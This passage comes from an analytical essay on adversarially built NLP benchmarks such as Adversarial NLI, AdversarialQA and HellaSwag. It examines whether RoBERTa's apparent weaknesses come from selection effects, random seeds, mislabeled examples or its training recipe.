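| XLNet-Large | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 67 | 54 | 55 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 76 | 57 | 57 |

The A1 examples were written against BERT, so A1 can serve as a baseline for comparing RoBERTa with other models. RoBERTa does about as well on A1 as BART, XLNet and ALBERT, and better than ELECTRA, but it does worse than all four on A3. From A1 to A3, RoBERTa's score drops by 4 points relative to BART's, 5 relative to XLNet's, 9 relative to ALBERT's and 16 relative to ELECTRA's. Because it drops relative to all four, RoBERTa probably does have a real disadvantage on A3, even after training on A3 examples.

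The new sources of premises in A3 could also have favored the other models. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes a lot of news and story-like writing, so unfamiliarity isn't an obvious explanation, but the scores don't rule it out. A2 avoids this problem because its premises, like A1's, come from Wikipedia. The handicap on A2 is only 1 point against BART and XLNet, 4 against ALBERT and 10 against ELECTRA. With 1,000 examples in each set, a difference of 1 point could easily be chance. ELECTRA's figure is large partly because it did so badly on A1, which might mean that it shares some of BERT's weaknesses.

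The size of the handicap also depends on the scores used. On the test sets reported by Nie and colleagues, RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6.2 points on A1 but trails it by 1.8 on A2 and 3.9 on A3. RoBERTa's handicap is therefore 8.0 points on A2 and 10.1 on A3, compared with 1 and 5 on the development sets. Most of the difference comes from XLNet's accuracy on A1, which is 67.6% on the test set and 74% on the development set. The two studies used different examples and separately fine-tuned models, and either could explain the gap. Phang and colleagues later tested a wider range of models on the same rounds.

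### What kinds of inference defeat each model

If RoBERTa has a particular blind spot, the examples that defeat it should contain more of some kind of inference, and RoBERTa should do worse than other models on that kind. Williams and colleagues made it possible to check this by having a linguist label all 3,200 development examples, which took several hundred hours. The labels cover 40 types of inference in five main groups:

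- Numerical examples involve dates, ages, counting and other numbers.
- Basic examples include word meanings, comparisons, negation and idioms.
- Reference examples depend on working out who or what a word or name refers to.
- Tricky examples involve changes in word order, implied meanings or wordplay.
- Reasoning examples require outside facts or a judgment about what is plausible.

An example could have several labels, but the linguist gave it a label only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right answer. A second linguist independently labeled 300 examples. The two agreed 89% of the time on the numerical label but only 59% of the time on the reasoning label, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Results for numerical examples are therefore much more reliable than those for reasoning examples.

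Numerical examples make up 40.8% of A1, 38.5% of A2 and 20.3% of A3. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in A2 might have occurred because training the adversary on A1 improved its handling of numbers. They also point out that the sources of the premises affect these figures. Numerical inferences occur in 39.7% of examples with Wikipedia premises, 17.2% of those with news premises and 3.5% of those with fiction premises.

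The numerical share of examples dropped in A3 almost entirely because of the new premises. According to the published figures, 2,200 examples have Wikipedia premises: all 2,000 in A1 and A2, and 200 in A3. About 873 of these are numerical. A1 and A2 contain 793 of them, about 40% of their examples. The remaining 80 must be in A3, where they are also about 40% of the Wikipedia examples. The numerical share therefore hardly changed while the source stayed the same. The RoBERTa adversaries made fewer numerical errors than BERT because they made fewer errors overall, but there is no sign that they improved more with numbers than with other kinds of inference.

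Negation is a better candidate for a weakness specific to RoBERTa. It matters in 5.6% of the A1 examples and 9.8% of the A2 examples, although both use Wikipedia premises. Nie and colleagues found that a fully trained BERT scored 64.9% and RoBERTa 62.2% on the negation part of a test built by other researchers. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the other five parts.

Other results don't fit this explanation. XLNet scored only 59.9% on the negation test but did slightly better than RoBERTa on A2. After training on all the rounds, RoBERTa gave the correct label an average probability of 55% on the A2 examples with negation, higher than its average for any of the five main groups in that round. If negation was a weakness, further training seems to have removed it.

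The five main groups don't show a blind spot either. The table compares XLNet and RoBERTa by the average probability each assigned to the correct label. A positive number means XLNet did better.

| XLNet's lead over RoBERTa, in points | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Basic | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| Reference | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Tricky | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning | −1 | 2 | 5 |

RoBERTa's largest deficit is on basic examples in A2 but on numerical ones in A3, so no single group accounts for its disadvantage in both rounds. The comparison with BERT is similar. On A3, the BERT adversary gave the correct label a higher probability than the RoBERTa adversary from round 2 in all five groups, by 5 to 8 points. We would expect such an even lead if the same cues misled BERT less often. If BERT had one skill that RoBERTa lacked, its lead should be concentrated in the examples that need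 that skill.

These figures come from the study's detailed tables because three column headings in its summary table appear to be in the wrong order. For example, the "reference" column lists numbers that the detailed tables give for basic inferences. The 2020 preprint by Williams and colleagues has the same problem, so its finding that reference examples are the hardest seems to be based on the numbers for basic inferences.

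### Whether the models make the same mistakes

In their preprint, Williams and colleagues claimed that different models make similar mistakes, based partly on five models with implausibly low scores, including XLNet and BART. XLNet-Large gave the correct label an average probability of only 13% to 19% on A1, depending on the kind of inference, although its training data included A1 examples. Nie and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 67.6% for XLNet on that round, and the published version of the preprint gives 74%.

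A mix-up in the order of the labels could explain the low scores. If a program read the three labels in the wrong order, so that none kept its meaning, it would count every correct answer as wrong and about half of the wrong answers as correct. In the published version, XLNet's accuracy is 74% on A1 and 52% on A2, which this error would turn into 13% and 24%. Its A2 results in the preprint range from 22% to 26%, and BART's scores fit the same pattern. Whatever the cause, the preprint is not good evidence that some models share mistakes with one another but not with RoBERTa.

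In the published version, Williams and colleagues replaced most of the models and recalculated the correlations. The answers of RoBERTa, BART, XLNet, ELECTRA and ALBERT all correlated positively with the correct labels (0.36 to 0.47) and more strongly with one another (0.54 to 0.65). RoBERTa was no longer an outlier, since its answers correlated almost as strongly with XLNet's (0.64) as with those of the RoBERTa adversary from round 3 (0.66).

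It is easier to see what these numbers mean as rates of agreement. If two models give the same label on a share p of the examples, the correlation between their answers is

r = (3p − 1) / 2.

A correlation of 0.64 means RoBERTa and XLNet gave the same label on about 76% of the examples. Their overall accuracies were 56% and 58%, so if their errors were independent, they would have agreed on only about 42%.

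RoBERTa was wrong on 44% of the examples, so it and XLNet can't both have been right on more than 56%. They must therefore have given the same wrong label on at least 20%, which means XLNet repeated at least 45% of RoBERTa's errors. If the models' errors were independent, it would have repeated about 21%. This is much better evidence of shared mistakes than the preprint offered. It doesn't show where the mistakes came from, since both models had trained on the same examples and could have learned the same misleading cues from them.

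BERT's answers correlated at only 0.09 to 0.15 with those of the five newer models. The BERT in this comparison is the adversary from round 1, which had trained only on SNLI and MNLI and gets every A1 example wrong, so the low correlations don't show that BERT has unusual weaknesses.

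## How selection, random seeds and disputed labels create apparent weaknesses

A test made of one model's errors makes that model look weaker than it is, because some of the errors happened by chance. When researchers retrain the model with a new random seed, it gets some of these questions right even though it hasn't improved. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for its extreme results tends to have less extreme results the next time.

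### Lucky and lasting errors

Suppose model X always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 100, and has an even chance on the other 200. Its accuracy is about 80%. The run used to select the adversarial questions fails the 100 hard questions and about 100 of the uncertain ones, so the adversarial test has about 200 questions. A new run fails the hard questions again but gets about half of the uncertain ones in the test right, so it scores about 50 out of 200, or 25%. The new run is no more accurate overall, because it also fails about 50 uncertain questions that the first run got right, and the test leaves those out.

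More generally, let p be the share of runs in which the model gets a question right. The expected score of a new run on an old run's errors is

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p).

In the example, this is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. If every p were 0 or 1, the new run would score zero, because every error would recur.

Now suppose a second model, Y, is exactly as good as X. It is unsure about the same 200 questions and always fails 100 others, but only 60 of those are questions that X always fails. On the test made of X's errors, Y gets 40 of the hard questions and about 50 of the uncertain ones right, for a score of 45%. Retraining X raises its score from 0% to 25%, which leaves a 20-point gap. That gap comes from the 40 questions that X always fails and Y always answers correctly. These are real weaknesses in X, but Y always fails 40 other questions that X answers correctly, and the test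 excludes those because it contains only X's errors. A retrained adversary can thus score lower than another model on its own test set even if neither is weaker overall.

Regression to the mean also affects comparisons between large language models. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of Llama and Qwen models item by item. Accuracy mostly rose on items where the baseline model had scored low and mostly fell on items where it had scored high. Regression alone should affect every subject similarly, but the Llama comparison showed a loss in physics and a gain in law, while the Qwen comparison showed the opposite. So real differences between models can exist alongside regression to the mean.

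### Retraining the three adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues measured how many of their adversary models' errors were due to the random seed. They retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the seed. The table gives exact match on the test set written to fool each model.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with new seeds | 11.6 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
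| People | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Share of the gap to people that retraining removes | 19% | 30% | 27% |

The standard deviation across runs was only about one point, and the results on the validation sets were similar. The collection method may have increased the number of accidental errors, because a writer who keeps rewording a question stops as soon as the model fails, and the model may have only narrowly failed on the final wording.

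Retraining closes less than a third of the models' gap with people, but most of the remaining gap comes from questions that are hard for both BERT and RoBERTa. On the RoBERTa set, BERT models trained only on SQuAD average 17.3%, only 1.2 points more than the retrained RoBERTa models. The original RoBERTa adversary trailed BERT by 17.3 points on that set.

That comparison understates RoBERTa's remaining disadvantage, which is 3.7 points, because RoBERTa leads BERT by 2.5 points on the BiDAF set, the neutral case. The original adversary trails people by 58.7 points. Of that gap, 16.1 points disappear on retraining, 3.7 are specific to RoBERTa, and 38.9 reflect difficulty that BERT largely shares. By this measure, retraining removes about four fifths of the weakness that seemed specific to the RoBERTa adversary.

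The same calculation for BERT gives an initial handicap of 28.8 points on the BERT set, and retraining removes about two thirds of it. Bartolo and colleagues report elsewhere a higher exact match of 24.4% for BERT models trained on SQuAD. With that figure, retraining removes 85% of the handicap.

The retrained models start from the same pretrained weights as the adversaries, so they keep any lasting errors that come from pretraining. RoBERTa's last 3.7 points could therefore resemble the 20-point gap between X and Y. They are evidence that RoBERTa has lasting errors that BERT lacks, but not that it has more lasting errors than BERT.

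### How AFLite filters a test set

Adversarial filtering allows a broader test of selection, because software can repeat the filtering with many adversaries. Phang and colleagues used AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to filter a collection of commonsense problems. AFLite removes examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict from a model's internal representation of the text, because such examples may contain cues that give away the answer.

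Phang and colleagues adapted it to evaluation data as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data, such as 10% of MNLI.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining training example and each evaluation example into a vector.
3. Fit a simple classifier to a random subset of the training vectors (50,000 for MNLI). Use it to predict the labels of the other training examples and of all the evaluation examples. Repeat this with 64 random subsets.
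4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Remove every evaluation example that scores at least 0.75. Remove the most predictable training examples above the same threshold, up to a fixed number (10,000 for MNLI).
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer training examples than the fixed number reach the threshold, or when the training pool has shrunk to a set size.

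An evaluation example that 60 of the 64 classifiers label correctly scores 0.94, so the algorithm removes it. One that 40 classifiers label correctly scores 0.63 and stays, so the filtered set includes examples that most of the classifiers got right, not only the adversary's errors.

The original algorithm filters a dataset before the training-evaluation split. Phang and colleagues kept the evaluation examples out of classifier training, so those examples couldn't influence the filter. Their version can also remove any number of evaluation examples in one round, and in most cases the first round removed more than half.

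Repeating the rounds makes the filter much more effective. On SNLI, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) compared the full algorithm with a single pass that used one model. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the examples left by the single pass and 62.6% on an equally large set left by the full algorithm.

### Results with 18 adversaries

Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Their 18 adversaries ranged from small MiniBERTa models to DeBERTa models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and included BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

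Models generally scored lower as the adversary got stronger. The strongest adversaries brought every model close to chance on MNLI and SNLI, but most models stayed far above chance on the commonsense questions. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the tasks as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so filtering with a weak adversary leaves the examples that break those rules, which other weak models also get wrong. A stronger adversary gets those examples right, so the filter removes them.

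The order of the models depended on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the commonsense tasks, the better models still tended to rank higher, but not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full data with its rank on data filtered against the same pretrained model. No model rose, and almost all fell, usually by several places, except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

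Le Bras and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of BERT and RoBERTa on filtered data. They filtered SNLI against three models, including ESIM (an older recurrent network), and trained new models on the remaining examples.

| SNLI accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Filtered against ESIM | Filtered against BERT | Filtered against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
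| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa's lead | 1.3 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa leads on every version, so the ranking does not reverse. Its lead is 4.0 points larger on the data filtered against BERT than on the data filtered against RoBERTa, which is the direction we would expect from selection. If we treat the ESIM version as neutral, BERT has a handicap of 5.4 points on the data filtered against it, while RoBERTa has none on the data filtered against it. The filtered training sets also range from 92,000 to 138,000 examples, so small differences between the columns may have other causes.

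Much of the difficulty again carries over between models. RoBERTa loses 21 points on data filtered against BERT, compared with 30 on data filtered against itself.

### Unfair selection or noise near chance

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, because the result depends on which adversary was used to filter it. Or a strong adversary may leave mostly very hard examples, on which all models are close to guessing, so the models' order is largely random.

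A rough calculation shows that noise could easily change the order of neighboring models in the ranking. If 1,000 examples remain after filtering, a score of 40% has a standard error of 1.5 points, but eighteen models spread over a range of 10 points are only about 0.6 points apart on average.

Noise alone can't explain why models fall in the ranking when the filter uses their own pretrained weights. If the changes were random, a model in the middle of the ranking would rise about as often as it fell. Noise in near-chance scores is also a poor explanation for the inconsistent rankings on the commonsense tasks, where most scores stayed well above chance. Noise probably accounts for much of the reshuffling on MNLI and SNLI, but selection also seems to put the model used in the filter at a disadvantage.

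Phang and colleagues still think adversarial data can be useful if it represents the task well. The filtered tests are harder for nearly every model, and some instability is to be expected once the easy examples are gone. This defense, like the one in *Dynabench*, doesn't show which of two closely matched models is better.

### Disputed and mistaken labels

Adversarial selection also favors examples whose labels people dispute. Each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five people, and at least three of them must agree. On average, 88.5% of the labels for an MNLI example agree. Phang and colleagues found that this figure fell to 79.8% after filtering against BERT-Large, 75.4% against RoBERTa-Large and 73.2% against the strongest DeBERTa model. Agreement was about 91% among the examples that the filter removed in its first round.

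A small number of wrong labels can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 inference examples are mislabeled, and a model finds the true answer 90% of the time. It makes 97 real errors on the 970 correctly labeled examples. On the other 30, it gives the true answer 27 times, and each of these counts as an error because it doesn't match the label. It gets the other three wrong, and about half of those answers happen to match the label. The mislabeled examples therefore account for about 23% of its apparent errors, although they make up only 3% of the data. For a model that finds the true answer 95% of the time, the share is about 38%. When an adversarial dataset is built from the examples a model gets wrong, using a more accurate model therefore selects a higher proportion of mislabeled examples.

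Wrong labels also slightly favor the weaker model, which is more likely to give the same wrong answer as the answer key. In the example, the weaker model scores 5% on the mislabeled examples and the stronger one scores 2.5%. Even if 38% of a test set were mislabeled, this difference would shift the gap between the models' overall scores by only about one point. That shift could contribute to a small reversal, such as BERT's lead on the RoBERTa set, but could not produce the larger gaps in Adversarial NLI.

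Low agreement doesn't always mean a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and having models predict the distribution of people's answers, instead of scoring the models against a majority vote.

The human scores in the SNLI table, which Le Bras and colleagues calculated from the five original labels, roughly indicate how much disputed labels matter. Filtering against RoBERTa lowered human accuracy by 10 points and RoBERTa's by 30, so disputed labels probably explain some of RoBERTa's drop but not most of it. They should matter less in Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, where other people checked the test examples.

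The problem can be much larger in tests at the edge of human expertise. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected academic questions that leading language models couldn't answer. About 13,000 of these questions went to expert reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500. GPT-4o still scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

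In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the exam. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 (some only in the written explanation) and left 689 as uncertain. On the questions whose wording or answer they changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after them. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by about 4.5 points on the original versions of these questions but led by about 3.5 points on the corrected ones, so its apparent weakness relative to Gemini came from the faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence for the corrections, which may have inflated the gains. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam.

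### The 18 models on human-written adversarial data

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on the development sets of Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. They fine-tuned the models only on ordinary data, using SNLI and MNLI for inference and SQuAD for question answering.

On A1, the first round of ANLI, about half the models performed at chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On A2 and A3, most models were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary for both of those rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, models generally did worse on the sets written against stronger adversaries, but almost all had an F1 above 20. On both datasets, the better models still tended to score higher.

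RoBERTa did worse than many models besides BERT, as it did in the comparison by Williams and colleagues. Any model with lasting errors of its own would do badly on data that people had written to expose them, so this result doesn't show that RoBERTa has more blind spots than those models. To find out whether RoBERTa is unusual, researchers would have to collect data against several of the other models in the same way.

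Phang and colleagues drew only tentative conclusions on this point, because only two of the models they tested, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were also adversaries. The strongest adversaries distorted the rankings most in the filtering experiments, and neither of these two was among them. Adding more adversaries would be expensive, because people have to write a new dataset for each one.

### Using several adversaries or leaving the adversary out

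After their retraining experiment, Bartolo and colleagues suggested using an ensemble, meaning a group of adversaries, so that a dataset depends less on one run. The effect depends on which models are in the group. Suppose we keep only the questions that three runs of model X all fail. In the earlier example, these are the 100 hard questions and about 25 of the 200 uncertain ones. A new run of X scores 10% on them, while Y scores 42%. The gap between these two equally good models grows from 20 points to 32 because combining seeds of X removes most of its accidental errors, so its lasting errors make up a larger share of the dataset.

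If we instead keep the questions that one run of X and one run of Y both fail, we get 60 hard questions and about 50 uncertain ones. New runs of X and Y both score about 23%, which is fair because the models are equally good. But the test now excludes the 40 questions that only X always fails and the 40 that only Y always fails. Selecting questions with an ensemble of different models can therefore make a benchmark fairer, but it also removes the evidence that the models have different weaknesses.

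Each example in A2 and A3 had to fool only one of the RoBERTa runs, so examples that one run got wrong by chance could still be included.

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting examples by how many adversaries select them. They note that this would take much more computation and wouldn't resolve disputed labels. It could make that problem worse, because good models tend to "fail" the same mislabeled examples. Models outside the group would also keep an advantage. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives the example of SWAG, which fooled most models when it appeared but was soon largely solved by BERT.

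An easier remedy is to leave the adversary out of the results. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a dataset is. Their filtering results suggest also excluding other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. This works for a public benchmark but doesn't help to compare BERT with RoBERTa. In AdversarialQA, it would rule out the comparison on the sets collected against BERT and RoBERTa, leaving only the set collected against BiDAF, where RoBERTa is ahead.

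### Contrast sets

Test writers can also avoid selection effects by working without a model. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to slightly edit existing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. One sentence describes how an astronaut's career progressed once NASA had picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. A model that relies on the general wording will probably give the same answer both times.

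A contrast set consists of an original example and versions of it altered by experts. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. The experts didn't choose examples because a particular model got them wrong, so the sets don't overrepresent chance errors that would disappear if that model were retrained.

Models still did much worse on the altered examples, with scores falling by 5 to 26 points across ten datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and it was consistent on 59% of the sets. BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, so harder or faulty examples can explain only a small part of the models' drop.

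For most of the datasets, experts took one to three minutes to write each example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the creators of a dataset write its contrast sets before release, because experts who write them later may already know how existing models fail, which could reintroduce some of the bias. Their own ten contrast sets carry this risk, since they made all of them for existing datasets.

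A model that fails on a contrast set's small changes hasn't learned the distinction they test, but a model that succeeds may still fail on changes that nobody wrote. Gardner and colleagues tested only one model on each dataset, so their results don't compare BERT with RoBERTa. Researchers could make that comparison by running several seeds of both models on the same contrast sets. Sets that add or remove negation would be a good place to start, because negation was the most plausible RoBERTa weakness among the types of inference in Adversarial NLI.

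## Whether the architecture or the training recipe is responsible

If a model's architecture causes a weakness, the weakness should reappear with new fine-tuning seeds, in new pretraining runs and after pretraining on different text, and further training shouldn't remove it. Models with a different architecture shouldn't have it when trained the same way. If they do, the weakness may come from the shared training data.

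Most studies check only one or two of these conditions. BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture, so the differences between them can only come from the training recipe or from chance. Comparisons with other networks matter for the broader claim that each class of model has its own weaknesses.

### Further training as a test

Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced inoculation by fine-tuning, which tests whether further training on a few hundred hard examples removes a model's weakness. If this training doesn't help, they attribute the weakness to the model family.

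Liu, Schwartz and Smith used pairs of networks with different designs. For inference, they compared ESIM, which is recurrent, with a simpler network that only matches up the words of the two texts. Both recovered quickly when "and true is true" had been added to the hypotheses, but neither recovered on misspelled words. The failure on misspellings therefore can't be attributed to one design in particular. It could come from something they share, such as their training on MNLI or their lack of language-model pretraining.

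The question-answering test used Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence is about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". After training on 400 such examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its ordinary score fell by 7%. QANet, which isn't recurrent, showed the same trend. Both had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

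BiDAF can learn a simple regularity from a few hundred examples, so its failure to learn from the questions in AdversarialQA is not due to a general inability to adapt. People write those questions in many different ways, which leaves no simple regularity to learn.

Pretrained transformers can also lose accuracy on ordinary examples in this way. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to a RoBERTa-Large model that judged statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved the model's accuracy on similar examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

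### The amount of pretraining text

How well inoculation works also depends on how the network was pretrained. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve small RoBERTa models, the MiniBERTas, from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these models with the published RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

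Each model was fine-tuned on sentences whose labels fit two rules at once. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a", so a model could learn either the grammatical rule or the surface one. Each test sentence fit only one of the two rules, so the model's answers showed which rule it was following. A score of 1 meant that a model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the surface rule. The 20 tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

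Most of the models could learn a grammatical rule when it was the only one that fit the training data. When a surface rule also fit, the MiniBERTas mostly followed that instead. Only RoBERTa-Base consistently tended towards the grammatical rule, and even it often followed the surface rule.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The 1-billion-word models began to favor the grammatical rule when these made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word models never fully switched. On one task, RoBERTa-Base needed only 10 such sentences in 10,000.

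Under the rule that Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed, the 1-million-word models' weakness would seem to belong to their model family, but similar networks with more pretraining didn't have it. If inoculation fails, the weakness probably existed before fine-tuning, but the architecture may not be the cause. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, and RoBERTa-Base also learned from other kinds of text.

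BERT's pretraining text has about 3.3 billion words, which puts it between the largest MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-Base. We would therefore expect BERT to rely on surface cues more than RoBERTa does. That fits RoBERTa's lead on examples written to fool BERT, but it doesn't explain why RoBERTa would do worse than BERT on anything.

### RoBERTa on a dataset filtered against BERT

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest case of a training recipe removing a weakness. Its 70,000 questions are built from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Each question gives the start of a text and four possible endings. One ending is real, and GPT, an early OpenAI language model, generated the other three.

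In each round of filtering, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-Large to pick out the real endings and replaced the generated ones that it easily recognized. People then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. Every round started from pretrained weights, and the software chose at random between two versions of BERT-Large, one of which ignores capital letters. The filter therefore didn't depend on the accidental errors of one run.

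Zellers and colleagues also kept a public leaderboard, which gives these accuracies on the test set. Guessing would score 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 41.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Large | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| People | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |

When the dataset appeared in May 2019, BERT-Large scored higher than any other model tested, even though it had been used to filter the questions. The questions had exposed a weakness that all the models of the time shared. RoBERTa, whose score was added to the leaderboard in July, closed almost four fifths of the gap between BERT and people with the same architecture as BERT, so the architecture can't have been what made the questions hard for BERT. Filtering against BERT doesn't fully explain the difference either, because GPT wasn't used as the filter and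 still scored lower than BERT.

Zellers and colleagues estimated from earlier models that, without better algorithms, reaching human performance would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining. RoBERTa got most of the way to human performance with about 17 times as much computation as BERT.

It is less clear which part of the recipe helped. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was 46 points on WikiHow and 23 on video captions. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes many web pages, so it may have seen similar how-to articles, or even some of the same ones.

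RoBERTa may also have been better at detecting machine-written text, which isn't the same as having better common sense. On SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, BERT scored 86.7% with the full question and 74.8% when it was given only the endings, so it had evidently learned to recognize the style of the generated endings.

Changing the pretraining method can also help without a new architecture. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) pretrained RoBERTa-Large to withstand small disturbances to its input. This raised its F1 by 3.4 and 2.1 points on two versions of Adversarial SQuAD. But on the HellaSwag leaderboard, it scored only 0.4 points higher than the original RoBERTa.

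### Chance differences between fine-tuning runs

The training recipe can't explain differences between models trained with the same recipe. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-Base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. They tested all 100 models on HANS, a set of inference examples on which simple rules of thumb fail, such as answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

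HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. The correct label is non-entailment in all the HANS examples below.

| Test | Example | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Phrase after the subject | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
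| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If annotators had worked against a run that scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, they could have filled a dataset with such examples. That dataset would seem to reveal a weakness of BERT, although another run of the same model got two thirds of these examples right. The failure on passives, however, occurred in all 100 runs, so it probably comes from the pretrained model, MNLI, or the two together.

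The runs also seem to have learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides them into a group that made some use of syntax and a group that treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. It cites later work that found the two groups in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Small random differences at the start of fine-tuning can therefore lead to different strategies.

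On ordinary data, the runs were much more alike. All 100 runs got 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples right and 526 wrong. A run with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 errors, so about a third of them were common to every run. McCoy and colleagues thought some of those 526 examples were mislabeled.

These runs used BERT-Base, but the adversaries in AdversarialQA and Adversarial NLI included BERT-Large, which may be less stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned both sizes 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.8 points for BERT-Base and 2.2 for BERT-Large. Without the part due to the limited number of test examples, the figures were 0.2 and 2.1. The BERT-Large runs therefore differed in quality much more than the BERT-Base runs, which were almost equally good. The gap between the two models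 may be smaller with more training data.

### Chance differences between pretraining runs

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if researchers repeated pretraining too. Sellam and colleagues did this with the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-Base models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times per task and counted how often pairs of models gave the same answer.

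| Agreement between two fine-tuned models (%) | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS examples labeled non-entailment | 88.3 | 81.9 |

A new pretraining run increased disagreement between models by about half on both tests, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Accuracy on the HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. One pretrained model can therefore have a systematic failure that other models trained with the same recipe don't share.

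Sellam and colleagues showed this most clearly with gender bias. They trained models to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how strongly the models' choices correlated with the gender balance of occupations. Over 25 fine-tuning runs each, one pretrained BERT had an average correlation of 0.37 and another had 0.57. A difference that large would be unlikely if the two were equally biased (p = 0.009). Both had the same architecture and training recipe, so the difference must come from randomness in pretraining.

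The original BERT also differs from its reproductions, the MultiBERTs, which scored on average 1.9 to 2.9 points higher on SQuAD 2.0 (95% confidence interval). Part of this gain comes from the recipe, because Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs for twice as many steps and on full-length sequences throughout. But the gain is larger than BERT's 1.5-point lead over RoBERTa on the RoBERTa set, so a slightly different BERT could have produced a noticeably different comparison.

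### Comparing different architectures

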